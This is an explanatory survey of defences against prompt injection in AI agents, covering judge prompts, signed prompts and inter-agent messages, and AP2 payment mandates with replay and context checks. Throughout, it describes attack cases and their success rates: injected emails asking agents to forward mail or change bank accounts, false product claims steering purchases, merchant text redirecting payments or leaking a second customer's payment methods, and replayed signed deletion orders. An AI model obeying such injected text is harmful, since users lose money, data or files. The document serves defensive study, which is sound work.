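2. Does any passage depart from that by addressing the AI or giving instructions?
3. Did each value in the proposed action come from a descriptive passage or from an instruction?
4. Does the action serve the user's stated goal?

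The second question is hard to answer from an email's words alone. One worked example in the judge's prompt is an email to a user called Emma, apparently from her colleague David, asking her to forward the thread to an outside address. The prompt tells the judge that the email is really meant for the agent, although it greets Emma. That verdict is right, but the email reads like an ordinary request from one person to another. The clue is that Emma's original instruction named a different recipient. If she had only written "Can you deal with this?", the judge would not have had that clue.

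Sequeira and colleagues tested the judge on its own with 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 runs that contained a successful attack. It blocked 2.0% of the legitimate runs and missed 4.6% of the attacks. These error rates cover all four questions together, and the researchers do not report one for the audience question alone. The rates depend heavily on the prompt, since the same model blocked 18.0% of legitimate runs and missed 24.5% of attacks with a simpler, untuned prompt. The complete program, which used the judge for only 3.1% of decisions, blocked 3.6% of legitimate runs and missed 3.2% of attacks.

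Those results come from a dataset in which users usually put at least one important detail, such as the account number, in the request. The researchers also tried the program on older benchmarks whose users leave such details to a file or message, as in "read payments.txt and pay the bill". Without any training on those benchmarks, the program's two versions allowed only 79.1% and 64.4% of legitimate runs to finish. There were only 126 legitimate runs, and unfamiliar sequences of tool calls also contributed to the errors. Still, Maria's request resembles these prompts more than the detailed ones, because it leaves everything to the supplier's email.

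Careful wording can also defeat the judge, which looks for instructions in places where it expects description. The supplier's statement "we have changed our bank account" is a description, and Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the judge will not reliably stop a false invoice that looks like a real one. Wei and colleagues saw the same weakness in three attacks through web pages, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated orders to change a record as suspicious but accepted a false statement that two records did not match.

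### Why no fixed rule settles it

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a general reason for these failures. Suppose the thread that Maria forwards includes a message from the finance director, approving the new bank account. In one possible world she wrote it, and in another the supplier invented it. If the agent sees exactly the same evidence in both, it must respond in the same way in both. Let p be the probability that it changes the account:

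- If the approval is forged, the agent carries out the attack with probability p.
- If the approval is genuine, the agent fails to do its job with probability 1 − p.

The two probabilities add up to 1, whatever rule the agent uses and however good its model is. A stricter rule makes one error less likely only by making the other more likely.

The argument holds only when the evidence is identical in both cases, and the researchers acknowledge that such pairs need not always exist. Better evidence can distinguish the two cases. If the supplier's email is attached with a valid signature, the agent can at least verify that his domain sent the text. If the director's approval is attached with her domain's signature and the date of her message, the agent can tell it from an approval that the supplier typed himself.

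The best evidence is often outside the message. Wu and colleagues attacked email agents with messages that misrepresented the state of the user's mailbox, so that a harmful action looked like routine maintenance. The attack succeeded in 73.54% of 480 controlled trials and worked at least once on each of the 63 applications tested. Older attacks that gave the agent new orders succeeded in less than 9% of trials. In a prototype, having the agent check the claim against the real mailbox blocked the attack effectively. None of the existing applications made this check. The purchasing agent could similarly look for the director's approval in the company's own mail or accounting system instead of trusting the quoted copy.

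No record can show what Maria meant by "this", so the agent may have to ask her. It could reply with a short list, such as "confirm delivery on 14 May" and "change the supplier's bank account", and let her approve each item separately. If she answers "yes", her mail program may quote the supplier's text below her answer, and her domain will sign that text again. The agent can avoid this problem by giving each item its own reply address, as in the mailing-list example of Gillmor and colleagues, and ignoring the body of her reply. This method still depends on Maria reading the list before she approves it, and people who receive many such questions may stop reading them.

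## Signed prompts and signed messages between agents

Maria's domain signs every email it sends, so its signature is not approval of any particular instruction. Several proposals call for signing the instructions themselves, so that an agent or the software around it can tell them from other text. The proposals differ mainly in which conditions of use the signature covers and in whether ordinary code or the language model does the checking.

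### A secret word for "delete"

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) proposed an early scheme that uses no cryptography. It replaces each sensitive command word with a string that rarely occurs in natural language, such as "toeowx" for "delete". A program called the encoder rewrites the authorised user's instruction, so that "Delete this file" becomes "toeowx this file". Other text, such as an email that the agent is summarising, reaches the model unchanged. The model is instructed or further trained to issue the real deletion command only when it reads "toeowx", and to issue an invalid command when it reads "delete".

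A simple search for the word "delete" would miss requests that are indirect or in other languages, so Suo used GPT-4 as the encoder. It made the right replacement in every direct, foreign-language and reworded request, and in 96.67% of requests that only implied deletion. Suo then built two receiving models, one by prompting GPT-4 and the other by training ChatGLM-6B. Neither issued the deletion command in response to an attacker's text. The ChatGLM model did not always obey the genuine user's signed commands, and in the multilingual group it obeyed only 73.34% of them.

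The attackers in these tests did not know the string, and the scheme's security depends on the string staying secret. This is hard to guarantee because "toeowx" works like a password and, unlike a signature, is the same in every deletion instruction, whatever the file, date or reader. Anyone who sees "toeowx this file" once, in a log or a shared conversation, can write "toeowx every file" in an email to the agent, and the model cannot distinguish it from a genuine instruction. An attacker may also learn the string by persuading the model to repeat its instructions. Suo suggests a separate set of strings for each user, which would limit the damage from one leak.

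Quotation also causes a problem if the user pastes a supplier's email into her request. The encoder receives one text from an authorised person and would probably replace the supplier's "delete" as well as hers.

### Signing where a prompt came from

*Protecting Context and Prompts*, published in February 2026, uses real signatures and moves the decisive check out of the model. It covers the prompts that agents write as they work. A user might ask an agent to "analyze quarterly sales data", and the agent might derive the prompt "search for revenue in Q4_report.pdf". The agent signs each prompt that it derives:

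**signature = Sign( Hash( text, identifier, parent, policy, metadata ), agent's private key )**

The parent is the prompt from which the agent derived the new one. Each prompt also carries the text and signature of the root prompt, which is the user's original request. A verifier can therefore compare the latest step with the original request without collecting every step in between.

The policy lists allowed resources, denied resources and constraints such as read-only access. For each derived prompt, the software combines the policies of the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation. It allows a resource only if all three policies allow it and none denies it, so a derived prompt can never have more permissions than its parent.

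Suppose the sales report contains a hidden line telling the agent to search a file called credentials.txt. The agent obeys and signs the prompt it writes with its own key, so the signature is valid. The search still fails, because the user's root policy denies access to everything with "credential" in its name and every derived prompt inherits this denial. Code in front of each tool checks the signature and the policy and refuses access.

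The policy stops this attack, while the signature only protects the prompt and its policy from alteration. If the hidden line asks for something the policy allows, such as emailing the report to the wrong colleague, both the signature check and the policy check pass. The paper acknowledges that its methods do not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. It proposes an optional check in which a language model scores how far a prompt has drifted from the root request, but the score is only advisory.

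The paper reports 100% detection and no false positives across six categories of attack. Its writers promise appendices with the full details of the evaluation if a venue accepts the paper, so readers cannot yet judge how hard the attacks were.

### Hashes inside the prompt

*A2AS*, which engineers from AWS, Google, Salesforce and other companies published in 2025, relies more on the model. It wraps each input in tags that name its source, such as a user or a tool, and contain a short hash. Code computes the hash from details such as the input's origin, content and metadata. It checks the hash before the model reads the input, and can reject the input if the hash doesn't match. The paper compares this to HMAC, in which the sender and the verifier use a shared secret key to compute a check value. The secret key is essential because an attacker can compute a plain hash for any text.

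In one worked example, a user asks an email assistant to review her mail for a weekly report. Her request has one hash and the mail tool's reply has another. One of the emails in the reply orders the assistant to forward mail to an attacker. The hash on the reply is valid because the tool did return this text, so the model has to reject the order itself, using rules in the prompt that tell it to distrust anything inside the tool tags. In the example, the model notices the attack and leaves the email out of the report, but this is an illustration, not a test result.

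The paper concedes that models may interpret such rules differently or follow them only in part. Leong tested defences written into prompts and found that they worked on some models but not others, and that rewording the attack could defeat them.

### Signing the action

*CONTINUITY*, from September 2026, assumes that an attacker controls the model completely, and gives no authority to anything the model writes. Its signatures cover structured records:

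1. A root grant states whom the agent works for, the task, the permitted tools and limits such as a maximum amount.
2. Each program that then handles the request signs an envelope containing the current version, together with a receipt for what it changed.
3. If every step is in order, a verifier issues an execution permit for one exact action.
4. The program that carries out the action checks the permit again immediately beforehand, including whether anyone has revoked the grant in the meantime.

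The receipts are necessary because a program can sign a bad change. Suppose a policy gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter looks up the merchant's bank account and signs the result. A compromised adapter could insert an attacker's account. Its signature would be genuine, the payment tool would be on the approved list, and a permit issued afterwards would cover the attacker's account exactly. *CONTINUITY* therefore also requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that the account in the payment belongs to merchant 9.

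A similar rule applies to outside data. An amount from an invoice can enter a payment only with a signed release, which covers the value, the document it came from, the field it may fill and a permitted range. Without a release, the system stops and requests validation. This rule would prevent Maria's purchasing agent from using the new bank account in the supplier's email until a trusted validator had released it.

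The designers ran 2,560 simulated attacks, based on 32 kinds of fault in four fields of work. The full system allowed no harmful action, completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision. A reduced version, which checked policy at the gateway and issued a permit for the final action but did not verify what happened in between, allowed harm in 65.6% of the attacks.

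These tests used no language model, because the designers inserted the harmful actions directly. The results therefore show, as the designers say, that the code enforces its own rules against faults they had thought of. The designers also warn that a trusted validator can be wrong. If it misreads an invoice and releases the wrong amount, the rest of the system will enforce that amount.

### The same prompt in another session

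The table compares the four schemes by the conditions of use from the first section, plus the session, which is the conversation or task where someone gave the instruction.

| Condition | Suo | *Protecting Context and Prompts* | *A2AS* | *CONTINUITY* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | None | None named | None named | The program that will carry out the action |
| Purpose | One kind of command, such as deletion | The policy's allowed and denied resources | Optional, through an applied policy | One exact action |
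| Nonce | None | Sequence number in each tool request | None named | Yes, for a single use |
| Expiry | None | Timestamp that must be recent | None named | Yes |
| Session | None | Identifier of the session's context | Possible as metadata | Task identifier |
| Who checks | The model | Code, with an advisory score from a model | Code checks the hash, and the model interprets the tags | Code |

Suppose that on Monday the finance director sends a filing agent the signed instruction "Delete the draft invoices in the shared folder," and the agent does so. A contractor who can read the logs copies the instruction and its signature and submits them in a new session on Thursday, when the folder contains new drafts that people still need.

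With Suo's scheme, the agent deletes the new drafts. The contractor could also have changed "draft" to "all", because the secret string does not protect the words around it.

*A2AS* prevents an attacker from changing the words, but whether an exact replay passes depends on the implementation. If the hash covers only the origin and content, a sentence replayed on a later day has the same hash and passes. A developer could include the session and time in the metadata and compare them with the current session, but the framework does not require this.

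*Protecting Context and Prompts* uses almost this case as an example and describes three checks that should stop the replay. The request's sequence number must match the current one, its timestamp must be recent, and the signature must cover the identifier of the current context. The identifier is particularly important because every context starts counting at 0. Without it, the number on Monday's third request would match again on Thursday's third request. However, the paper's printed procedure for the code that guards the tools omits all three checks. It checks only the signature and the policies, so code that followed it literally would allow the deletion if the policies did.

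With *CONTINUITY*, Monday's permit is useless on Thursday because the agent has already used its nonce, the permit has expired, and it names another task. The director's sentence has no authority of its own, but it can still influence the model, which may propose the deletion again. If Thursday's root grant does not cover deletions in that folder, the verifier refuses. If the grant does cover them, and the surrounding software has recorded the old sentence as the director's current instruction, the deletion could receive a new, valid permit. *CONTINUITY* acknowledges that it depends on the surrounding software to keep a complete record of the text the model saw and where that text came from.

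### What a valid token still allows

Leong's monitor checks records before the model reads them, and it rejected the 750 bad ones this way. It also checks each tool call before it takes effect and enforces the token's scope, which defines the files the holder can delete. The agents tried 83 times to delete something outside that scope, and none of the attempts succeeded. In 34 of them, the path looked permitted but led to a forbidden place through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), so a check of the path's text alone would have allowed them. A separate set of 473 attacks on the monitor exposed one programming flaw, which Leong fixed.

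In another experiment, Leong ran four multi-turn attack scenarios on 37 models. On average, the models made the harmful deletion call in 45.2% of cases when they read unsigned text, and in 2.5% when a notice replaced it.

The holder of a valid token caused a deletion in 31 of 42 trials, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a trusted-author rule. Leong calls such a holder a deputy, meaning a party with delegated, limited rights. The monitor had no reason to object in any of these trials, so the other 11 presumably failed because the model did not make the call.

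The owner of the files could issue a narrower token, such as one for a single named file, but would then have to know in advance which file the deputy should delete. This is easy for a single task, but it defeats the purpose of an agent meant to work out for itself which files are out of date.

In the corrected version of his paper, dated 20 October 2026, Leong withdraws his earlier statement that he had released his code and data, so other researchers cannot yet repeat the trials.

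### Lists of requirements between agents

When agents share a task, they pass the user's requirements to each other in messages that models write. A2A, a protocol for exchanges between agents, lets an agent sign its "card", a description of the agent and its abilities. Chen and colleagues point out that A2A defines no such protection for messages. Encrypted connections protect a message between two services, but a relay between the agents decrypts it and can change it before passing it on.

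The experiment used requests with three settings, such as values for an access grant or a payment. Each request contained two mandatory requirements, some preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. An orchestrator agent read the request and wrote a hand-off. Two worker agents proposed values for different settings, and a fourth agent, the merger, made the final decision. The researchers designed the preferences so that an agent that lost track of the main requirement would violate it by following them.

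They compared six versions of the hand-off, called arms. The table shows the percentage of runs in which Qwen3-8B carried out a decision that violated a requirement. Each figure is based on 48 tasks.

| Arm | How the requirements travel | No attack | Altered in transit | False policy in a tool result | Line added before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Free text, no check | 62.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
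| J | Structured list, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 79.2% |
| JL | Structured list, with a language model checking the decision | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | Not tested |
| M | Unsigned list of quotations and testable conditions, with code checking the decision | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| MS | The same list, signed | 14.6% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| MSO | Signed list built from the correct requirements | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |

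The signature made a large difference only when an attacker altered the list in transit. Without the signature, the code enforced whatever condition the attacker had written. With it, the system refused to act in 97.9% of the altered runs and broke down in the rest. An attacker who can change messages can still stop the work but can't redirect it.

In runs without an attack, most of the improvement came from the code that checked the final decision, and much of that improvement consisted of refusals. Arm MS made a correct decision in 43.8% of those runs, as often as arm J, and declined to decide in 39.6%. Of 61 first decisions that violated a requirement, the code flagged 78.7%, while a language model with the same information flagged 59.0%.

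Models that make fewer mistakes gain less from the checking. With a structured list and no attack, gpt-oss-20b violated a requirement in 2.8% of runs and gemma-4-12b in 8.3%. With signed lists, the rates rose to 11.1% and 16.7%, because the orchestrator sometimes extracted a requirement wrongly and the code then enforced the mistake.

The "signed" arms used an HMAC with a single secret key rather than signatures in the strict sense, so the software could not have distinguished one agent from another. The researchers later repeated the checks on all 832 stored lists with Ed25519, a public-key signature scheme, and every verdict was the same. Each list also contains a task identifier and a nonce, and the receiver checks that the list belongs to its own task, so a list from an earlier task would fail.

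### A line that arrives before the signature

The adversarial line in the last column of the table withdrew the main requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The code guards against requirements that the model invents by keeping an item only if its quotation appears word for word in the request. This does not help against the added line, because that line is part of the request the orchestrator received.

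The main requirement was missing or wrong in 62.5% of the signed lists. Signed and unsigned lists led to similar numbers of violations. Both did better than arm J because the code could still enforce the requirement the attacker had left alone. In a small test of 12 tasks with GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, violations with signed lists rose from 8.3% to 75.0%.

Chen and colleagues then wrote eight rules for the step between reading the request and signing the list. One rule is that user-written text must reach the orchestrator separately from forwarded text. Another is that the signer should refuse if the request contains a word of obligation, such as "must", that no item on the list accounts for. They wrote code for six of the rules and applied it to 240 recorded runs. The code blocked all 76 violations that had followed the added line.

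The rule about unaccounted obligations caught all 76. The attacker's line had removed the requirement from the list, but the user's original sentence was still in the request, and no valid item covered it. Separating user-written text from forwarded text changed no decisions, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Among requests that nobody had attacked, the code also refused 45.8% with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. These refusals did less harm than the percentages suggest. Of the 22 requests it refused with Qwen3-8B, only 4 would have ended in a correct decision, while 7 would have ended in a violation and 11 would have failed or ended in a refusal anyway.

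The researchers call this a best case because they built the code's list of search phrases from the attack lines. An attacker who uses different wording might not trigger the rule. The code would also miss an item that quotes the user's sentence correctly but changes a number in the condition derived from it.

The tasks are also easier for code to handle than most business correspondence, because every requirement can be written as a condition on whole numbers. The finance director's instruction to "skip the second approval this once" would be much harder to write that way.

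One of the two rules they did not test is that a person should confirm any item that authorises an irreversible act and see the sentence it came from. If Maria's purchasing agent followed this rule, it would show her "change the supplier's bank account" next to the supplier's sentence about his new account, and she could see that the item did not come from anything she had written.

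## Payment mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A permit for one exact action, as in *CONTINUITY*, suits payments well because a payment has an amount, a payee and a moment when the money leaves the account. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, works similarly, using signed mandates to record what the user approved. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups are continuing to standardise it.

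### Intent, cart and payment

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes the three mandates AP2 began with. The user signs an intent mandate, a free-text goal such as "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10". The merchant signs a cart mandate with the items and prices. The user's wallet signs a payment mandate, which authorises a particular card for that cart.

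AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the credential provider (usually the user's wallet), the card network and the merchant's payment processor. Either kind can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorises one finished purchase, while an open mandate sets constraints on a purchase the agent has yet to find.

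A user who is present approves closed mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. In an example from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the screen shows one Adult Holland Lop Rabbit at $150. A user who wants the agent to buy something in her absence approves open mandates instead. These contain the agent's public key and constraints such as acceptable products, permitted merchants and a maximum amount. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the user's open ones. Code at the merchant and the credential provider then checks that the purchase meets every constraint.

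### What version 0.2 binds

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore relies on conditions in the signed data that a misled agent cannot change.

| Misuse | What the mandate contains to stop it | Status in version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a stolen payment mandate for another purchase | A hash of the checkout that the merchant signed | Required |
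| Another agent uses the open mandate | The public key of the agent that the user approved | Required |
| An attacker combines a closed mandate with the wrong open one | A hash of the open mandate | Required |
| An attacker presents a checkout mandate in another session | A hash that the merchant compares with its latest checkout | Required |
| Someone uses a mandate long after the user signed it | An expiry | Optional, with a short one recommended for open mandates |
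| The agent buys something the user would not accept | Constraints on products, merchants and amounts | Optional |

Each mandate also names its type, for example "mandate.payment.1", and verifiers must match the name exactly, so the type works as a purpose field. The example closed mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also has an audience and a nonce. The audience is only the word "merchant", which any shop could take to mean itself, but the shop's name is in the checkout it signed, and the mandate's hash covers that checkout.

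AP2 leaves the companies that deploy it to choose the constraints and the expiry, and to decide how the agent turns a user's wish into a mandate and how it picks the right mandate for a purchase. Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, written for the early version, also includes the lifetime of intent mandates in its guidance for implementers.

### Retries, redirected payments and logs

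Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, examined what can happen to a valid mandate while software is handling it. They work at eBay and published the study in February 2026, before version 0.2. Agents repeat requests that seem to have failed, run tasks in parallel and write detailed logs, and each of these habits creates an opportunity for misuse:

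- Somebody presents a mandate to the same merchant again while it is still valid. This doesn't need an attacker, because a badly configured scheduler can do it by retrying.
- An attacker presents a mandate for one task or merchant in the context of another.
- Someone with access to debugging logs or monitoring data copies a valid mandate and presents it himself.

According to the study, AP2 did not require verifiers to accept each mandate only once, or to check strictly at the moment of payment that the mandate was meant for the merchant being paid. It left each deployment to handle the risk of a mismatch between mandate and merchant.

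The researchers propose a verifier that sits between agents and merchants, and every request with a mandate has to pass through it. It relies on a nonce and on a hash of the context in which the mandate is valid:

**context hash = SHA-256( task, agent, merchant, scope )**

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the scope is the action the mandate permits. The mandate's signature covers this hash. The formula joins the four values end to end, so a developer should add separators to keep agent "12" with merchant "3" from giving the same hash as agent "1" with merchant "23".

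### The verification algorithm

For each request, the verifier takes these steps:

1. It reads the mandate from the request.
2. It checks the signature. If the check fails, it rejects the request with "Invalid Signature".
3. It subtracts the mandate's timestamp from the present time. If the result exceeds the permitted window, which is 60 seconds in the study, it answers "Mandate Expired".
4. It computes the context hash again from the request and compares it with the hash in the mandate. If they differ, it answers "Context Mismatch".
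5. It tries to store the nonce in a registry, using a command that succeeds only if the nonce is not already there. If the command fails, it answers "Replay Detected". The registry deletes each nonce after 60 seconds.
6. It accepts the request and forwards it to the merchant.

In step 4 the verifier must use values it can observe itself, such as the agent's authenticated identity and the address the request is going to. If it copied the merchant's name from a field the sender fills in, a thief could write the expected name there and send the money elsewhere.

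The command in step 5 checks for the nonce and stores it in a single atomic operation. If the verifier checked first and stored the nonce afterwards, two copies that arrived together could both pass the check.

The 60-second limits in steps 3 and 5 depend on each other. Normally a mandate is too old to pass by the time the registry deletes its nonce, but if the signer's clock runs fast, the mandate can still be replayed after that. If a mandate is dated five minutes ahead, its age is negative at first, which the printed procedure accepts. It then stays acceptable for six minutes, although the registry deletes the nonce after one. A slow clock at the verifier has the same effect. Lan and colleagues suggest tolerating clock differences of about five seconds. A verifier that does so should also reject timestamps further ahead than that and keep each nonce at least ten seconds longer.

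### One mandate, three requests

Suppose Maria's purchasing agent is buying a desk chair. At 10:00:00 it receives a signed mandate that specifies the task "chair", the agent "buyer-2", the merchant Northgate and the scope "one payment of $180". The table shows the real payment, a retry, and a copy that somebody took from a log and sent to a different merchant, Quickparts.

| Check | 10:00:02, payment to Northgate | 10:00:07, retry after a lost reply | 10:00:20, copy sent to Quickparts |
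|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Age | 2 seconds | 7 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Context hash | Matches | Matches | Does not match |
| Nonce | New, stored until 10:01:02 | Already stored | Not checked |
| Answer | Accepted | "Replay Detected" | "Context Mismatch" |

A verifier that checked only the signature and the expiry would have accepted all three. If the thief sends his copy to Northgate instead, the verifier rejects it at first because the nonce has already been used, and after 10:01:00 because the copy is too old. The verifier checks the merchant before it consults the nonce registry, so a thief who obtains the mandate before the agent has used it cannot use up the nonce by sending a copy to the wrong merchant.

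The retry is harder to handle. When the agent receives "Replay Detected", it knows that the mandate has already gone through the verifier, but not whether the order for the chair went through. The verifier stores the nonce before it contacts the merchant, so if Northgate's server is down at 10:00:02, the mandate is used up without a payment being made. This is better than paying twice, but the agent now needs a new mandate, and a user who approves each purchase herself has to approve this one again. The verifier could store the result of the first request with the nonce and return it to the retry, but the printed procedure does not include this.

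### The simulation

Lan and colleagues tested the verifier with simulated agents and a mock merchant, and compared it with a baseline that checked only the signature and the expiry. The verifier intercepted all of the attacks and rejected no legitimate requests, while the baseline intercepted none of the attacks.

These figures follow from the design. The baseline had to fail because it lacked the two checks that could have stopped the attacks, while the new verifier had a check for each kind of attack. The test shows that the code works when many requests arrive together, if the registry's storage is consistent, but it does not measure how many real payment systems lack these checks.

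The researchers also removed one check at a time. With only the nonce, the verifier stopped repeated payments to the same merchant but not redirected ones. In the chair example, the copy to Quickparts would succeed if it arrived before the agent's own request, because the registry would not yet contain the nonce. With only the context hash, the verifier stopped redirected payments but accepted the retry. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) gives a formal argument for a similar conclusion, that each binding a designer leaves out permits a different kind of reuse.

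Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second. In a separate breakdown, checking the signature took 2.5 milliseconds, the context hash 0.2 and the registry 1.0. Every verifier has to check the signature anyway, so the new protection adds only about 1.2 milliseconds.

The registry stopped growing at about 12 megabytes once the window was longer than ten seconds because the test lasted only ten seconds, so a longer window had nothing more to store. The researchers' claim that this plateau shows storage depends on peak traffic therefore needs correcting. At a steady 10,000 transactions a second, a 60-second window holds 600,000 nonces, about six times as many as the test could produce. At the same size per nonce, they would take up roughly 70 megabytes, which is still manageable.

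### What AP2 has adopted

Version 0.2 contains about half of the proposal. Its required hashes serve the same purpose as the context hash but are more exact, because they cover the merchant's whole checkout, including items and prices. The context hash covers the amount only if the scope includes it. The study's result of 0% for redirected payments therefore doesn't apply to a system that follows version 0.2.

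The main rule for single use applies to the agent, which must not sign a second closed mandate under the same open one until it has a receipt showing that a verifier rejected the first. Credential providers, networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. Placing the main rule on the agent is strange, since the threat that AP2 describes at this point is a shopping agent that acts on a prompt injection.

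AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key. This works if the model can't reach the key or alter the receipts. Without such code, a misled agent could use one open mandate to buy a chair from each of two merchants. Each merchant would see a valid mandate and not know about the other sale. The credential provider receives both payment mandates, so it is better placed to refuse the second if it keeps a record of the first.

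AP2 already requires the verifier to keep a record of earlier uses when a user allows an agent to use a mandate repeatedly, for example once a month and at most twelve times, because the verifier needs that record to check the limits. But AP2 does not list keeping a registry of used nonces among the duties of merchants and credential providers. A merchant that closes an order after payment would probably refuse a repeated request anyway.

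Lan and colleagues state that the new verifier works with existing mandates without changes to AP2. This seems too optimistic, because steps 4 and 5 read a context hash and a nonce from the mandate, and whoever creates the mandate has to put them there. The mandate formats in version 0.2 have no field for a context hash.

### Merchant text that changes the purchase

The eBay researchers acknowledge that their verifier cannot help if a prompt injection leads an agent to obtain a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. Louck and colleagues tested how easily this happens. In September 2026 they reported attacks on AP2's own sample software, version 0.2.0, which they had not modified. (They still use the older names for the mandates.) The attacker is a merchant who writes product descriptions, and the researchers divide the attacks into three families:

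- In Vault Whisper, the description tells the agent to fetch payment methods for a second customer as well. The sample wallet accepts whatever email address the agent supplies. This worked in 90% of 50 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
- In Branded Whisper, the description tells the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item, raising a price or paying someone else. This worked in 56% of 50 trials with the same model, and the resulting carts still had valid signatures.
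- In Selection Whisper, the description contains a false statement but no instruction. It might claim that the cheaper shoe is discontinued and that a dearer one is its successor. This worked in 73.3% of 90 trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and in 23.3% with the older 2.5 model.

The researchers improved the wording of Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper over three rounds against an undefended agent, and the rates for both come from the last round. The earlier rounds gave 32% and 60% for Vault Whisper, and 14% and 34% for Branded Whisper. A merchant who wrote a single description without testing it would probably do worse.

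No mandate can prevent the Vault Whisper attack, because the agent asks for the payment methods before a cart exists. Louck and colleagues reported the attack to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity, but it still worked on the sample software when they wrote the paper.

Selection Whisper is the hardest of the three to train a model against. Recent Claude Opus models followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in only 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios. When the researchers wrote the promotion as a fact, it succeeded in 71.8% of trials across 27 models from six companies. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different scenarios. The result is consistent with Wei and colleagues' attacks through web pages, where a model resisted orders but accepted a false statement.

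Some models resisted the promotion. Claude Opus 5 chose the promoted product in 1.2% of the main Selection trials, compared with 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and between 23.3% and 73.3% for seventeen Google models. Opus 5 tended to check availability with the merchant, suggest a third product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Price and size did not reliably predict resistance, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the much smaller Flash-Lite model of the same generation.

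The result also depended on how the text reached the model. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest version of the claim in all eight trials when a tester pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same claim, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. Agents normally receive product descriptions by fetching them.

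### Comparing the cart with the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), which uses the user's signed intent to limit what the agent may do and applies a different control to each family of attack. It mostly avoids judging the merchant's text.

The defence against Vault Whisper stops the agent from naming a customer. The agent supplies only its session number and receives a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant, until it expires. The researchers point out that the wallet could also stop the leak more simply, by checking that the account belongs to the current session. The token adds a further protection, because no other merchant can redeem it.

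To defend against Branded Whisper, the shopping software records each product and price it displays. Code then rejects a cart if it contains a product or price the user did not see, the quantity is too high, the total is wrong, or the payee is not the merchant that displayed the product. These checks compare identifiers and add up numbers, so rewording the description does not help the attacker. In tests, they stopped all seven kinds of altered cart and rejected no legitimate carts.

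AP2's own constraints would have stopped some of these carts too. The researchers applied them to recorded attacks on 27 models. A list of permitted payees caught all 634 redirected payments, and a limit equal to the requested price caught all 534 inflated prices. Neither caught the 597 carts in which the merchant had added an item without changing the total. The sample agent for purchases made in the user's absence sets such constraints, but the one for users who are present leaves them empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations.

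Selection Whisper passes every one of these checks. When the researchers ran them on 68 carts that the attack had influenced, the checks rejected none, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP can only flag such a purchase. If the user has not stated a budget and the cart contains a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request, the agent has to ask the user before buying. This rule flagged all 68 carts.

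The rule also interrupts people who want the better product. The researchers tested it on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It triggered a confirmation request for all 16 that stated no budget and for none of the 8 that stated one. The rule misses a promoted product that costs the same as the cheapest one, and it depends on the user reading the confirmation request.

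The rule is less clear when the user states a generous budget. Louck and colleagues write that a stated budget makes the question unnecessary, but elsewhere they rely on the question to catch more expensive products within such a budget. If the user isn't asked, someone who allows $200 for shoes can lose most of the difference between a $90 pair and a $200 pair to a false claim about stock.

### Why free text leaves the gap

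If the user signs "buy me running shoes", the $90 pair and the $200 pair both satisfy her request, so code has nothing to compare the cart with. A-VIP includes a secondary check that uses language models to compare the meaning of the request with the cart. It works poorly when the request names only a category, because such a request is not very similar to any particular product. A threshold strict enough to catch attacks would also reject many honest carts.

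Having the user approve the final purchase in person is only a partial remedy. The trusted surface shows her the $200 shoes, the merchant and the price, but it does not have to show her the $90 pair or the claim that led the agent to reject that pair.

Version 0.2 helps by replacing the sentence with constraints that code can test, but the shopping agent has to translate the sentence into those constraints first, and the specification leaves the method open. One of AP2's own examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for at most $1,000. The number of tickets and the price limit are easy to turn into constraints, but the position is hard unless the agent already knows which seats count as close and can list them. The agent has to repeat its understanding to the user before she signs. A merchant that finds the request too vague can insist that she return to confirm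 the purchase, although a merchant that wants to sell its most expensive seats has little reason to do so.

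## Genuine tool results delivered to the wrong task

A true tool result that arrives during the wrong task can mislead a shopping agent, just as a merchant's false claim about stock can. Tool results often carry no signature, and an agent trusts them because its own software fetched them. Signing them would not show which task they belong to. Unless code checks this, the agent is safe only if the model detects the mismatch.

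### The wrong order

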